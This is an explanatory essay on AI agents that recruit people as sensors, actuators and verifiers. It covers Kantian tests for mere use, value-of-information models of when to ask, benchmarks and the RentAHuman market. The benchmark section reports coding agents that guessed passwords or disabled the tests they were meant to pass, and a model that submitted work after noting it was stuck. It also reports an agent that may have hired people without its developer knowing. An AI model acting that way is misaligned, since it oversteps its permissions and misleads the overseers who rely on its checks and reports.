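# AI systems that use people as sensors or instruments, and how to keep them serving human judgement and abilities

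## What it means for an AI system to use a person as a sensor

An AI system uses a person as a sensor when it asks them for a fact it cannot detect itself and then acts on the answer. The fact may be as simple as whether a patient has a fever, how high a river is, or whether a parcel arrived dented. Software that carries out long tasks for people increasingly makes such requests, and the worry is that people will become part of a machine's sensing equipment and lose their say over what the machine does. The film *The Matrix* shows an extreme form of this worry, in which machines keep people alive for the energy their bodies supply.

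Much of the vocabulary comes from *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, a March 2026 essay in the magazine Noema by Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge. In one of his examples, a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, because the plan goes ahead on her judgement. When a system merely prompts her to check whether the patient has a fever, she does a thermometer's job. Her training is the same in both cases, and the fever check may well be more useful, but the software already determines what a fever will mean and what will happen next.

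Doctors ask nurses for patients' temperatures all day, and nobody thinks this demeans the nurse, so reporting a fact to someone who needs it can't be the problem in itself.

### Agents, tools and the Human API

In current usage, an agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction between steps. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition is broader and covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) narrows that definition to software built around one or more AI models. The environment of such software consists mostly of files, web pages, messages and responses from other programs.

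The language model at the centre of an agent produces text. To do anything else, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as two cities and a date for a flight search. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then continues. This exchange is called a tool call. The tool is usually reached through an application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed list of the requests a program accepts and the form of its replies. The caller doesn't need to know how the program works.

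A person fits into this scheme with little adjustment. In Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a question to the user is a call to a tool named AskUserQuestion. The model writes one to four questions with two to four answer options each. The program then waits, indefinitely if necessary, until the user answers, and the user's choice comes back as the tool's result. The program also pauses when the model needs permission, for example to delete files.

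Agents also ask people for help because they have no bodies. Bhatt uses the term *observation gap* for what an agent needs to know about the physical world but cannot perceive itself. He imagines a patient whose agent infers a possible neurological condition from the symptoms she describes. The agent cannot perform an MRI scan, so it books one and asks her to go. Once the scan exists as a file, the agent compares it with earlier images, flags anomalies, orders blood tests and books a specialist, all without asking her again. Robots and wearable devices may close parts of the gap, but Bhatt expects that what agents need to know will grow faster than what these devices can sense. He offers no measurements to support this forecast.

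The *Human API* is his name for the set of requests that an agent can make to a person, as it would call a piece of software. The agent might ask someone to listen for a dripping faucet, gauge the mood during a negotiation or check whether a wound is healing. Each request, or human query, takes some of the person's time and attention and reduces their privacy. An agent that treats people like any other interface has no reason to account for these effects unless somebody designs it to.

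Programmers used people in this way long before agents existed. Amazon's Mechanical Turk let them divide a large job among hundreds or thousands of online workers. The Hustle mentions a buyer who got 10,000 drawings of sheep for two cents each. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn said in a 2007 talk, *Human Computation*, "I treat human brains as processors in a distributed system". He had worked on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues put that effort to use by showing visitors scanned words from old books that character-recognition software had failed to read. Millions of people helped to digitise print, presumably many of them without knowing it.

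In earlier crowd-powered systems, as Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Tool*, a programmer decided beforehand what to ask people and what to do with their replies. An agent can write the question on the spot, choose whom to ask and change its plan according to the reply.

### Sensors, actuators and verifiers

A person can serve an AI system as a sensor who reports facts, an actuator who carries out physical acts, or a verifier who confirms decisions. These roles overlap in practice. Bhatt's list of sensing requests includes removing an object that blocks a security camera, which makes the person an actuator even though the purpose is to restore the camera's view.

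Tang and colleagues arrived at a similar division from the engineering side. Their framework describes each person to the agent by capabilities, information and authority. The agent breaks a task into subtasks and calls on the person when a subtask needs human judgement or a physical act, private knowledge or a preference, or someone's authorisation. They tested it on 32 people, half planning trips and half outlining stories. Each participant did one task with the agent leading and a comparable one in the usual way, with the person leading and the AI helping. Both versions used the same model and time limits. The agent-led version improved performance, and it lowered reported workload on the kind of task where AI is stronger than people.

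This is evidence that having an agent call on you can be pleasant and productive. Tang and colleagues also insist that the term "tool" describes a way of coordinating work and takes no authority away from anyone. Their experiment supports that claim only for people in a rather favourable position. The participants had volunteered, had filled in their own profiles the day before, knew what the system was for and could look at the finished itinerary, and no stranger's agent contacted them unexpectedly.

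Whether the verifier is the most powerful of the three roles depends on what the approval the agent waits for involves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions that expect different things of the human. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. They add that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. OpenAI's shopping agent Operator chose the goods and handed over control at the checkout, so the buyer bore the consequences of the software's choice. If an agent ranks job applicants and asks a manager to approve the top one, the manager faces any discrimination claim. For this reason, Bhatt treats bearing liability as a separate role.

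He describes the general trend as people moving from being "in the loop", where they have some control over where a process goes, to being "on call", where they answer when the process reaches them. The writer Cory Doctorow makes much the same contrast on his blog Pluralistic between a "centaur", a person whom a machine assists, and a "reverse centaur", a machine that uses a person as its assistant.

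How a person came to be involved matters as much as what they do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services, which can be another AI system. A hired worker takes on a task for pay, for instance through RentAHuman, a startup that lets agents book people to photograph a school building or put up signs. The education researcher Stephen Downes noted that Bhatt's essay conflates an AI that needs its own user's permission with an AI that hires people to watch or verify.

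Agents also query or model bystanders, who never chose to use them. Bhatt imagines an agent that wants to switch its user to a cheaper credit card and needs a Social Security number for the application. The user is in a meeting, so the agent calls his mother, who also knows the number and tends to answer her phone. This case is hypothetical, like most in the essay, but Bhatt also cites a user whose agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, using each employee who answered as a sensor.

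### When use becomes mere use

There are good reasons for agents to ask people for information. An agent that doesn't ask often guesses, and a wrong guess about a fever or a drug allergy can hurt someone. Bhatt, despite his criticism, grants that querying a human is almost always the safest option for the agent. People have also long reported facts to census takers, tax offices, doctors and insurers, and much of what these institutions do well depends on those reports.

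Some philosophers find value in being useful to others. In *Beyond (Non)-Instrumentalization*, an article on migration, Mieth and Williams (2023) argue that acting as a means for others can have dignity, and that exclusion can violate dignity as much as exploitation does. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026) similarly argues that AI may turn some workers into mere means and may also endanger the value that people find in being a means. Building AI systems that work without any help from people would therefore not obviously be an improvement.

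Immanuel Kant's ethics can permit all this. His formula of humanity, published in 1785, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always also as an end and "never merely as a means". This allows people to use others as means if they also treat them as ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives everyday examples of permissible use: diners use waiters to get a meal, waiters use diners to get tips, and a tourist who asks the way uses a stranger's knowledge of the town. The tourist in effect uses the stranger as a sensor.

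Kant's example of the forbidden kind of use is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing because he does not know about it. In Kant's phrase, the lender does not "contain" the end of the action in himself, meaning that he has not taken on the borrower's real purpose.

Philosophers disagree about how to turn that example into a rule. In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), Kleingeld proposes that one person uses another merely as a means when she does not, as a matter of moral principle, make the use conditional on his genuine consent. To give genuine consent, he must know which end he will serve, how he will serve it and what this will demand of him. Kant reportedly told his students that a servant under contract "must also will it", and he held that servants may withdraw their consent and end the contract.

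The condition applies to whoever is using the person, as an example from Kleingeld shows. A dictator selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments, and one of them happens to agree because he thinks the results will save many lives. His consent is real, but it doesn't make the dictator's conduct any better, because she would have gone ahead without it. Similarly, the mother on the phone might gladly read out the number, but if the agent was designed to send the query whatever she wanted, it was only by luck that she was willing.

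Three tests follow for anyone whom an agent calls on:

1. Does the person know the purpose?
2. Can they refuse?
3. Can their answer change the goal as well as the next step?

A person is a mere instrument to the extent that a system uses them for a purpose they do not know, cannot refuse or cannot influence. The first two conditions come fairly directly from Kant. The third goes further than he did, since the servant in his example agrees to the job without deciding what the household is for. It draws on the idea of containing the end, and is included for cases like that of the clinician, who may know why the fever matters and be free to decline the check but still have no authority over the treatment.

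None of the tests works in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes young hikers, lost on a mountain, who secretly follow a stranger down because he seems to know the way. He doesn't know their purpose and has no chance to refuse, yet many people would find it odd to say that they wronged him. People can also consent to arrangements that are badly wrong. In another case from the entry, a poor mother agrees, fully informed, to become a rich man's slave in return for her children's schooling.

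Derek Parfit's rough definition, which the same entry discusses, depends on attitude: one regards the other person as a mere tool and ignores their well-being and moral claims. This is a poor guide for software, which may have no attitudes at all. It is awkward even for people, since Parfit's own example is a gangster who sees a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee, but pays for his cup and wrongs nobody. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that AI systems are not moral agents of the kind Kant had in mind. If so, Kleingeld's condition has to apply to the people who build and deploy the agent, and they must consider whether their design lets it query a person only after getting consent that the person was free to withhold.

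### Four people who answer

A volunteer who counts birds for a conservation survey, with software choosing the sites that still need a count, is fully a sensor. But she knows what the counts are for and can stay at home if it rains. An odd result from her patch can lead the scientists to ask a different question, and she can argue with them about which questions are worth asking. This is close to the dignified usefulness that Mieth and Williams have in mind.

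An employee who follows orders is a harder case. He usually knows roughly what his work is for, and he can refuse by resigning, though that may not be much of a choice if he has rent to pay. His reports seldom change the firm's aims. Kant nevertheless thought that an employer may make direct use of a worker while the contract stands, and common sense mostly agrees, partly because the employee can influence the firm in ways other than his reports. He can object to a manager, join a union or talk to a colleague the manager listens to. If an AI agent that accepts only readings replaces the manager, these options become more limited, even though the contract is unchanged.

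The driver in Bhatt's insurance example photographs a dented car from several angles because the insurer's agent cannot. The insurer uses the agent both to assess damage and to flag possible fraud, so a request for one more photograph from the left may serve either purpose. If nobody has told her about the fraud check, she only partly passes the first test. She can refuse, but she would lose a claim that she has paid premiums for. Her photographs can change the payout but not what the agent is looking for. Her position is also mixed, because she chose the insurer but not its agent. For an ordinary claim this is probably tolerable, and not very different from posting photographs to a human assessor. The insurer could easily improve it by telling her what the pictures are for and giving her a person to appeal to.

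The nurse is in the worst position. In Bhatt's version, an agent that coordinates work asks a senior nurse whether one of the consultants has room this week for another difficult case. If the message comes from a system she does not recognise, she cannot tell who wants to know, or whether her reply will settle one patient's referral or feed a lasting profile of the consultant's capacity and her own readiness to answer. She can ignore the message in principle, but that is hard to do in a hospital, where an unanswered message might concern a patient. She cannot reply that the consultant is exhausted and the rota needs changing unless somebody built the system to accept such an answer. The consultant may never learn that the exchange took place.

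Designers can meet much of what the tests require, and they have begun to do so for users. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has rules for software that requests information from a user. The application must show which service is making the request, and it should make clear what the service is requesting and why. The user can accept, decline or cancel, although the standard suggests that the service might prompt again later after a cancellation. Anthropic's documentation goes some way towards meeting the third test, because it lets developers give users a way to reject a proposed action, suggest another or send the agent an entirely new instruction. All of these provisions rely on the application's own screen, which a nurse who gets a text message or a mother who picks up the phone does not have. Bhatt therefore wants separate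 rules on notice and consent for bystanders.

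## How an agent decides when to ask a person

Before asking a person anything, an agent has to weigh what the answer might improve against the trouble of getting it. Decision theorists have had a method for this since the 1960s. They call the expected gain from learning a fact before acting the *value of information*. Their rule is to ask when that gain is greater than the trouble of asking.

Suppose an agent is ordering lunch for a visitor and puts the chance that she is allergic to nuts at 10%. A satay is worth 10 points if she can eat it and −100 if she can't, while a plain rice dish is worth 8 either way. Ordering the satay without asking would average −1, so an agent that doesn't ask should order the rice and get 8. If it asks first, it can order the satay nine times out of ten and the rice otherwise, which averages 9.8. The question is therefore worth 1.8 points, and the agent should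 ask if interrupting her does less than 1.8 points of harm. Now suppose the kitchen has run out of rice and the only alternative is no lunch, worth nothing. The same question is then worth 9 points, even though the agent is just as unsure about the allergy, because it no longer has a safe dish to order without asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into agents that run on language models. The agent first works out V(b), the expected value of its best action given its present beliefs b. For each question it might ask, it imagines every possible answer y, updates its beliefs to b_y, and averages the value of the best action over the answers, weighted by their probabilities p(y). With c as the cost of a question, the net value of asking is

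net value = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

The agent keeps asking the question with the highest net value until no question has a positive net value, and then it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same comparison.

Dong and colleagues tested their agent on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis carried ten times the reward of a correct animal guess, so the agent kept asking questions for longer when diagnosing. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the agent relies on the language model's own probability estimates, which were worse for diseases than for animals. In one series of tests, the agent did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties per question. It still asked questions at the highest penalty, where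 the best policy was to ask none.

The rule implies that some questions are never worth asking. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it has authority to do, nor the value of its later actions. When a manager acts as a verifier, a click on "approve" may tell the agent nothing new but still be valuable because it allows the purchase to go ahead. So the rule can favour asking for confirmation whether or not the manager thinks about the purchase.

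### Searching, working or asking

Often an agent can look for the answer itself instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person. In its running example, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling a purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders.

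The model divides time into periods. In each period an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also submit a question. The question stays open while the agent carries on, and the agent withdraws it if a search finds the answer first. The manager is available in each period with a fixed probability, and answers at most one question when she is. A task ends when its work is done and its missing fact is known.

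A central controller makes all the choices, including which question the manager answers, and tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ (wC + cS + κQ) + ηH

The sum runs over the tasks. For each task, C is the number of periods until it ends, S is the number of searches, and Q is the number of questions submitted. Their respective weights are w, c and κ. H is the total number of answers the manager gives, each weighted by η.

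How long to keep searching depends on how likely the next search is to succeed. Let p be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and a the chance that one search finds it if it is there (the paper writes this as alpha). After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pa(1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − a)^k)

The denominator is the probability of k failures in a row, either because the answer isn't there or because it is there but every search missed it. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. Each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find, so q(k) falls.

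In this example, p = 0.6 and a = 0.5. A successful search spares the agent the burden of asking a question, so the expected saving from searching is q(k) times that burden.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving if a question costs 10 | Expected saving if a question costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
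| 3 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

If the agent's penalty is 2 for a search and 10 for a question, it searches twice and then asks, because a third search would add 2 and avoid only 1.4 on average. If the penalty for a question is 16, it searches three times.

This one-step rule simplifies the paper's model, which splits the cost of asking into several parts. Once an agent only has to get the answer, it must pay the answer fee and wait until the manager is next free, so a busier manager makes searching more attractive. The notification fee matters only until the agent has paid it, so the model has one limit on failed searches before asking and another after. In an example with the same p and a, Wang and colleagues find that an agent facing a low notification fee asks at once, then keeps searching while the manager is away until five searches have failed. With a very high fee, it searches six times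 before asking.

For many observation gaps, searching is pointless from the start. For example, nobody has yet recorded whether a patient has a fever this minute, so p is close to zero. The agent in this model would then always ask, since it can never act on a guess. Dong and colleagues' agent can guess but has no records to search. Real agents can do both, and guessing is often the easiest option if they aren't penalized for being wrong.

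### Why a good agent may ask often

Wang and colleagues show that it can be a mistake to judge an agent by how seldom it interrupts people. If the procurement agent still has prices to calculate, it can send its question now and calculate while it waits, so it loses little time. An agent with nothing else to do loses time whether it asks or checks the old orders, and may do better to check first. In one of their examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work.

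Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect, because asking early then commits them to less. With the same prices, allowing withdrawal lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 and again raises the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75%.

When several agents share the manager, the right time for one to ask also depends on the others' tasks, so scoring each task separately can't always give the right order. Suppose one task is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, and a second is less urgent but its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the manager should deal with the urgent one first. If a third task arrives that only she can answer, she should start with the second, because the agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer, leaving her free for the third.

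Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, and treats the extra loss from sharing the manager as a penalty that the two tasks impose on each other. If the manager is free half the time and two stuck tasks lose 4 and 1 per period of delay, the task that loses 1 waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2. The agent then asks a question only if the benefit outweighs the delay it causes to other tasks.

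The policy was tested on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks each, few enough to compare its cost with the true optimum. Its cost was 0.07% above optimal on average and 1.87% above in the worst case. This cost was 18% lower than when always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than when searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than when asking in random order.

Those three rules are crude, though. The saving was only 1.1% compared with a policy that plans sensibly for each task but ignores the queue for the manager. It grew to about 12% in simulations with 48 tasks, so coordination seems to matter mainly when many agents compete for one person. Wrong estimates of her availability or of the records made little difference on average, but in one four-task case they raised the cost to 10% above the optimum.

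In another case study, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. They made all 640 choices correctly and recognised every document that settled the question. The policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two others in one of them. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, it saved 11% compared with ignoring the queue, though this varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The "human" was a script that always returned the right answer, so the study is evidence about scheduling but provides little evidence about what it is like for people to receive the agents' questions.

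### Do current agents ask too much or too little?

Few agents in use follow such a policy. Most leave the decision to the language model, and until recently the models usually did not ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored AI assistants on asking clarifying questions and found an average of 24.2%, with twelve older models under 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

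Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a harder test. They took programming and database tasks that strong models could already solve and removed or muddled several facts in each, so that an agent would often discover a gap only after starting work. It could then put questions to a language model playing a knowledgeable colleague. Their measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that hit a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about:

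Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that needs fifty questions to uncover four of five gaps gets only 14.5%, despite its recall of 80%.

In April 2026, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given every fact, but 4% to 24% when they had to ask for missing ones. They failed for different reasons. OpenAI's models seldom detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model improved both at asking and at the tasks, and the training on database tasks carried over to programming.

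Newer models do far better. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 is second with 77.33, while GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. The figures appear to be percentages of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6, which led in April with 24%, now has 38.33, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Still, these tasks are nearly impossible without the missing facts, so a model that solves almost four-fifths of them must be asking most of the right questions. It may also be asking many useless ones, since a task counts as solved however many questions the model asks.

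Agents also persist when they should hand a problem over. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs the agent gathered enough evidence to tell that it needed help, yet in 33.5% it carried on until its budget ran out. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were meant to pass. Adding an explicit tool for escalating to a human cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. This suggests that part of the problem was that nobody had told the agents stopping was acceptable. However, one of the eight models hardly ever used the tool, and *CONTRA* (2026) also finds that coding agents often fail to ask necessary questions when left to decide for themselves.

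An agent can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at set points during the run. On one set of short tasks, agents that learned the true goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents that knew it from the start. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded 50% of the time, and those that learned it at 70% did no better than agents that were never told. Answers about which data to use kept some of their value until about halfway. The pattern was weaker on other tasks, and in code repair even late answers about the goal helped. Where the pattern holds, a person whom the agent consults late may have little influence on the goal.

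In 300 further sessions, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task lacked something, though some could be completed without it. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (3% versus 11%), so its extra questions may have been poor, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

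There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This is encouraging, but people rarely interrupt, so Claude Code could ask more often than that and still ask too rarely.

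Overall, agents have more often asked too little or too late than too much, but the newest ones have improved quickly. Almost all of this evidence comes from cases where agents asked whoever assigned the task about office work or code. It is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will call strangers or send people to look at things.

### What the price of a question leaves out

In their objective, Wang and colleagues treat the manager as a service with an availability and a penalty for each question. They assume that she never refuses, makes a mistake or gets tired, and the penalty is the same for her thousandth answer as for her first. Dong and colleagues also use a fixed penalty per question, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification and say that users should be able to decline to answer. Neither objective accounts for any skill people might lose by answering machines all day.

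The model has no entry for bystanders either, which can make them attractive to query. In Bhatt's credit-card example, the busy user would be a sensor with low availability and his mother one with high availability, and her time would count for nothing unless someone had assigned it a value. An agent using the model would therefore call her. The model's treatment of searching is also incomplete, because it includes only the cost of computing and software. If an agent reads its user's private messages to avoid interrupting her, the objective includes the attention saved but not the intrusion.

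The total also combines burdens on different people. In the withdrawal example, it falls by 0.05 because less delay and fewer searches subtract 0.80, while the extra notifications and answers add 0.75. This is a fair trade if the manager is the one who wants the purchases finished. But if the firm gets the speed and an employee gets the interruptions, the firm gains at the employee's expense, even though the total is the same.

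Asking may also change the person who answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a user study, found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept a recommendation that still has problems. An agent's questions could therefore weaken the user's judgement as a check on the agent, and a formula that treats the answer only as information would leave out this effect.

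The manager also has no say in the goal. She can tell the agent the longest acceptable delivery time, but she can't reply that the firm shouldn't be buying these parts at all. The model leaves out two of the three tests for mere use, which are whether she can refuse and whether she can influence the goal. The third, whether she knows the purpose, makes no difference to the result.

Designers could add some of what is missing by giving the agent a larger penalty for querying a bystander, or one that grows with each successive question, without changing the rule for when to ask. But if the penalty for delay is large enough, the agent will still call the mother, whereas a sensing budget, a fixed cap on queries, would stop it. Penalties are even less suited to handling consent, because Kleingeld's condition makes using a person depend on their agreement, and penalizing the agent for going ahead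 without it doesn't meet that condition, however large the penalty.

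## Markets where AI agents hire people

An AI agent that needs a person to observe or do something can offer to pay a stranger for it. Offering paid work partly addresses consent, because nobody has to accept the job. But people regularly accept jobs without knowing who commissioned them or what they are for.

RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, is the best-known market for such jobs. Its first slogan was "Robots need your body". When it opened, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said it was probably just a gimmick, but that it addressed a real limitation of language models.

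### From search to payment

People looking for work create profiles that list their skills, location and rates. An agent connects to the site through an API or the Model Context Protocol. It can search the profiles and book someone directly, or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants. The post specifies a price and the proof required, such as a photograph. The client pays the platform, which holds the money in escrow. The worker submits the proof, the agent collects it through the same connection, and the platform releases the money once the client approves.

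In *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by its investor Y Combinator, Liteplo describes his work as turning humans into API endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. This is roughly Bhatt's Human API with prices added.

An agent can in principle do all this alone, but a person can step in at any point. RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, offers clients the choice of picking a worker themselves or letting their agent do it. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) notes that the documentation also provides for a person to supervise and approve payments.

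Many of the tasks make the worker a sensor. Early listings included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, according to Semafor, and photographing things that an AI would find "fascinating or confusing" for $5. Other tasks, such as collecting parcels and holding up signs, make the worker an actuator. Semafor also mentions an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low. The agent seems to have initiated this errand itself, although the organisers had presumably given it the larger job.

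It is often hard to tell where a task came from. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in El País, describes a listing that offered €9 for walking in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it, which somebody did. The listing gave no reason, so the walker could refuse the job but couldn't know its purpose or influence it.

### A first count of the listings

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Two coders independently read every listing and marked those that raised a security concern. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. About 92% allowed remote work, which is surprising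 for a site that sells access to the physical world.

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing had reached the site without relying on the coders' judgement, because the platform's server gives every client's account a code that depends on how the client connects. By this measure, 204 listings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol. They call the last two groups "programmatic", a total of 99 listings, or 32.7%.

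This figure is a lower bound on the use of software, because a program can also operate the website through a browser. It doesn't set a minimum for how many listings AI agents decided to post, since a person with an API key can write a listing and have a simple script send it. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names including "User" and "Claude". That is too fast for someone filling in forms by hand, but a person could have written all 20 beforehand.

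A more suggestive case is an account named "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a program for writing code. Mehta and Deshkumar think a coding assistant may have been outsourcing parts of its work, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. If so, the developer set the goal and the agent decided to bring in other people. But Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a human was behind these posts too.

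The clearest example in the study of people used as sensors is an automated pipeline called GroundAssist. Its seven listings offered to pay people to telephone a public library. In one, the caller had to report the library's opening hours, the number dialled and the time of the call. The answers were to go to a web address where a program would read them, and Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that no human reviewed them on the way.

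They infer this partly from the addresses in the listings. Some always point back to the computer that opens them, which makes sense for a program sending data to itself. A worker who used one would have reached only their own machine, so part of the pipeline may have been an unfinished test. The design is still fairly clear. The software sends out a question, a person obtains the fact, and the software receives it.

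The person who answers the library's phone is a second sensor, and a bystander. Opening hours are public, so the harm is slight, but neither the caller nor the librarian can tell what the answer is for. There was also little observation gap to fill, since agents can already make phone calls, as in Bhatt's example of the 80 restaurants. Somebody must have set up GroundAssist and presumably chose what it checks, but the listings do not show who.

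Other listings were requests for help with fraud, impersonation or fake popularity on social media. People posted some of these through the website, so agents are not the only source of the problem. The study's reconnaissance category is broad, and includes both the library calls and a request to bring someone a cold drink at exactly 19:30 in Barcelona.

But an agent could make it easier to hide a harmful purpose. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer imagines an agent that splits the surveillance of one person into small errands for different strangers. Each worker would see only an ordinary request to observe something, and it would be hard to say who was legally responsible for the surveillance. This scenario is hypothetical, but the Porto listing shows that people will do a task whose purpose they cannot see.

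### Why the October figures look different

By October, agents seemed to account for much less of the site. Pérez Colomé reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as from an AI agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other".

YeckehZaare counted labels, whereas Mehta and Deshkumar, whose own data show that the two measures can differ widely, counted access channels. The two studies therefore don't show that most of the agents had left.

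| Listings | What the count uses | Human or website | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 in February (Mehta and Deshkumar) | Access channel | 204 (67%) | 99 (33%) |
| The same 303 | Label | 300 (99%) | 3 (1%) |
| 779 in the October report (Pérez Colomé) | Label | 676 (87%) | 103 (13%) |

In February, all 99 programmatic listings carried the label "human". Counting labels would therefore have shown almost no listings from software, although software had posted a third of the listings on the site. YeckehZaare warns that either the user or the platform sets the label and that nothing in the public data can verify it.

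The October figure is therefore compatible with a large programmatic share, but it isn't evidence of one. In February, the share had already fallen to 24% after the launch week, as the first rush of automated posting subsided. Labels other than "human" became more common between the two counts, perhaps because agents posted more or because their owners had become more willing to declare them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends repeating the February measurement on other platforms and over time before generalising from it.

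In the site's first weeks, some people used the board meant for agents to advertise themselves rather than to offer work, Wilkins reports in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*. The advertisers included a Swiss architect and someone whose post read "I do anything".

Neither count shows who set the goal. Liteplo told El País that "humans who run or use agents" post most of the listings. That could include both a company whose software posts tasks all night and someone who uses an agent but types out the listing himself. In Budapest, a worker earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The job was actually the idea of the client, Peter Weiler, an artist who was trying out the site.

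The unreliable label is also a problem for workers. Before taking a job, they may want to know whether a person will read the result and whether there is anyone to argue with, but in February they couldn't rely on the label to find out.

### Many profiles, little work

RentAHuman's front page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Two weeks after its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers, about two-thirds of that number. Many may have signed up out of curiosity rather than to find work. In February, only a fraction of registrants had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to get paid, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). Others cannot take paid tasks at all. The lawyer writing in JURIST registered from Iran and learned that bounties were not available in his country.

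The site's count of bounties made demand look larger than it was. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listings, the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties. They think the site probably counted each opening in a listing separately, so a request for 500 people to follow a social media account would count as 500 bounties.

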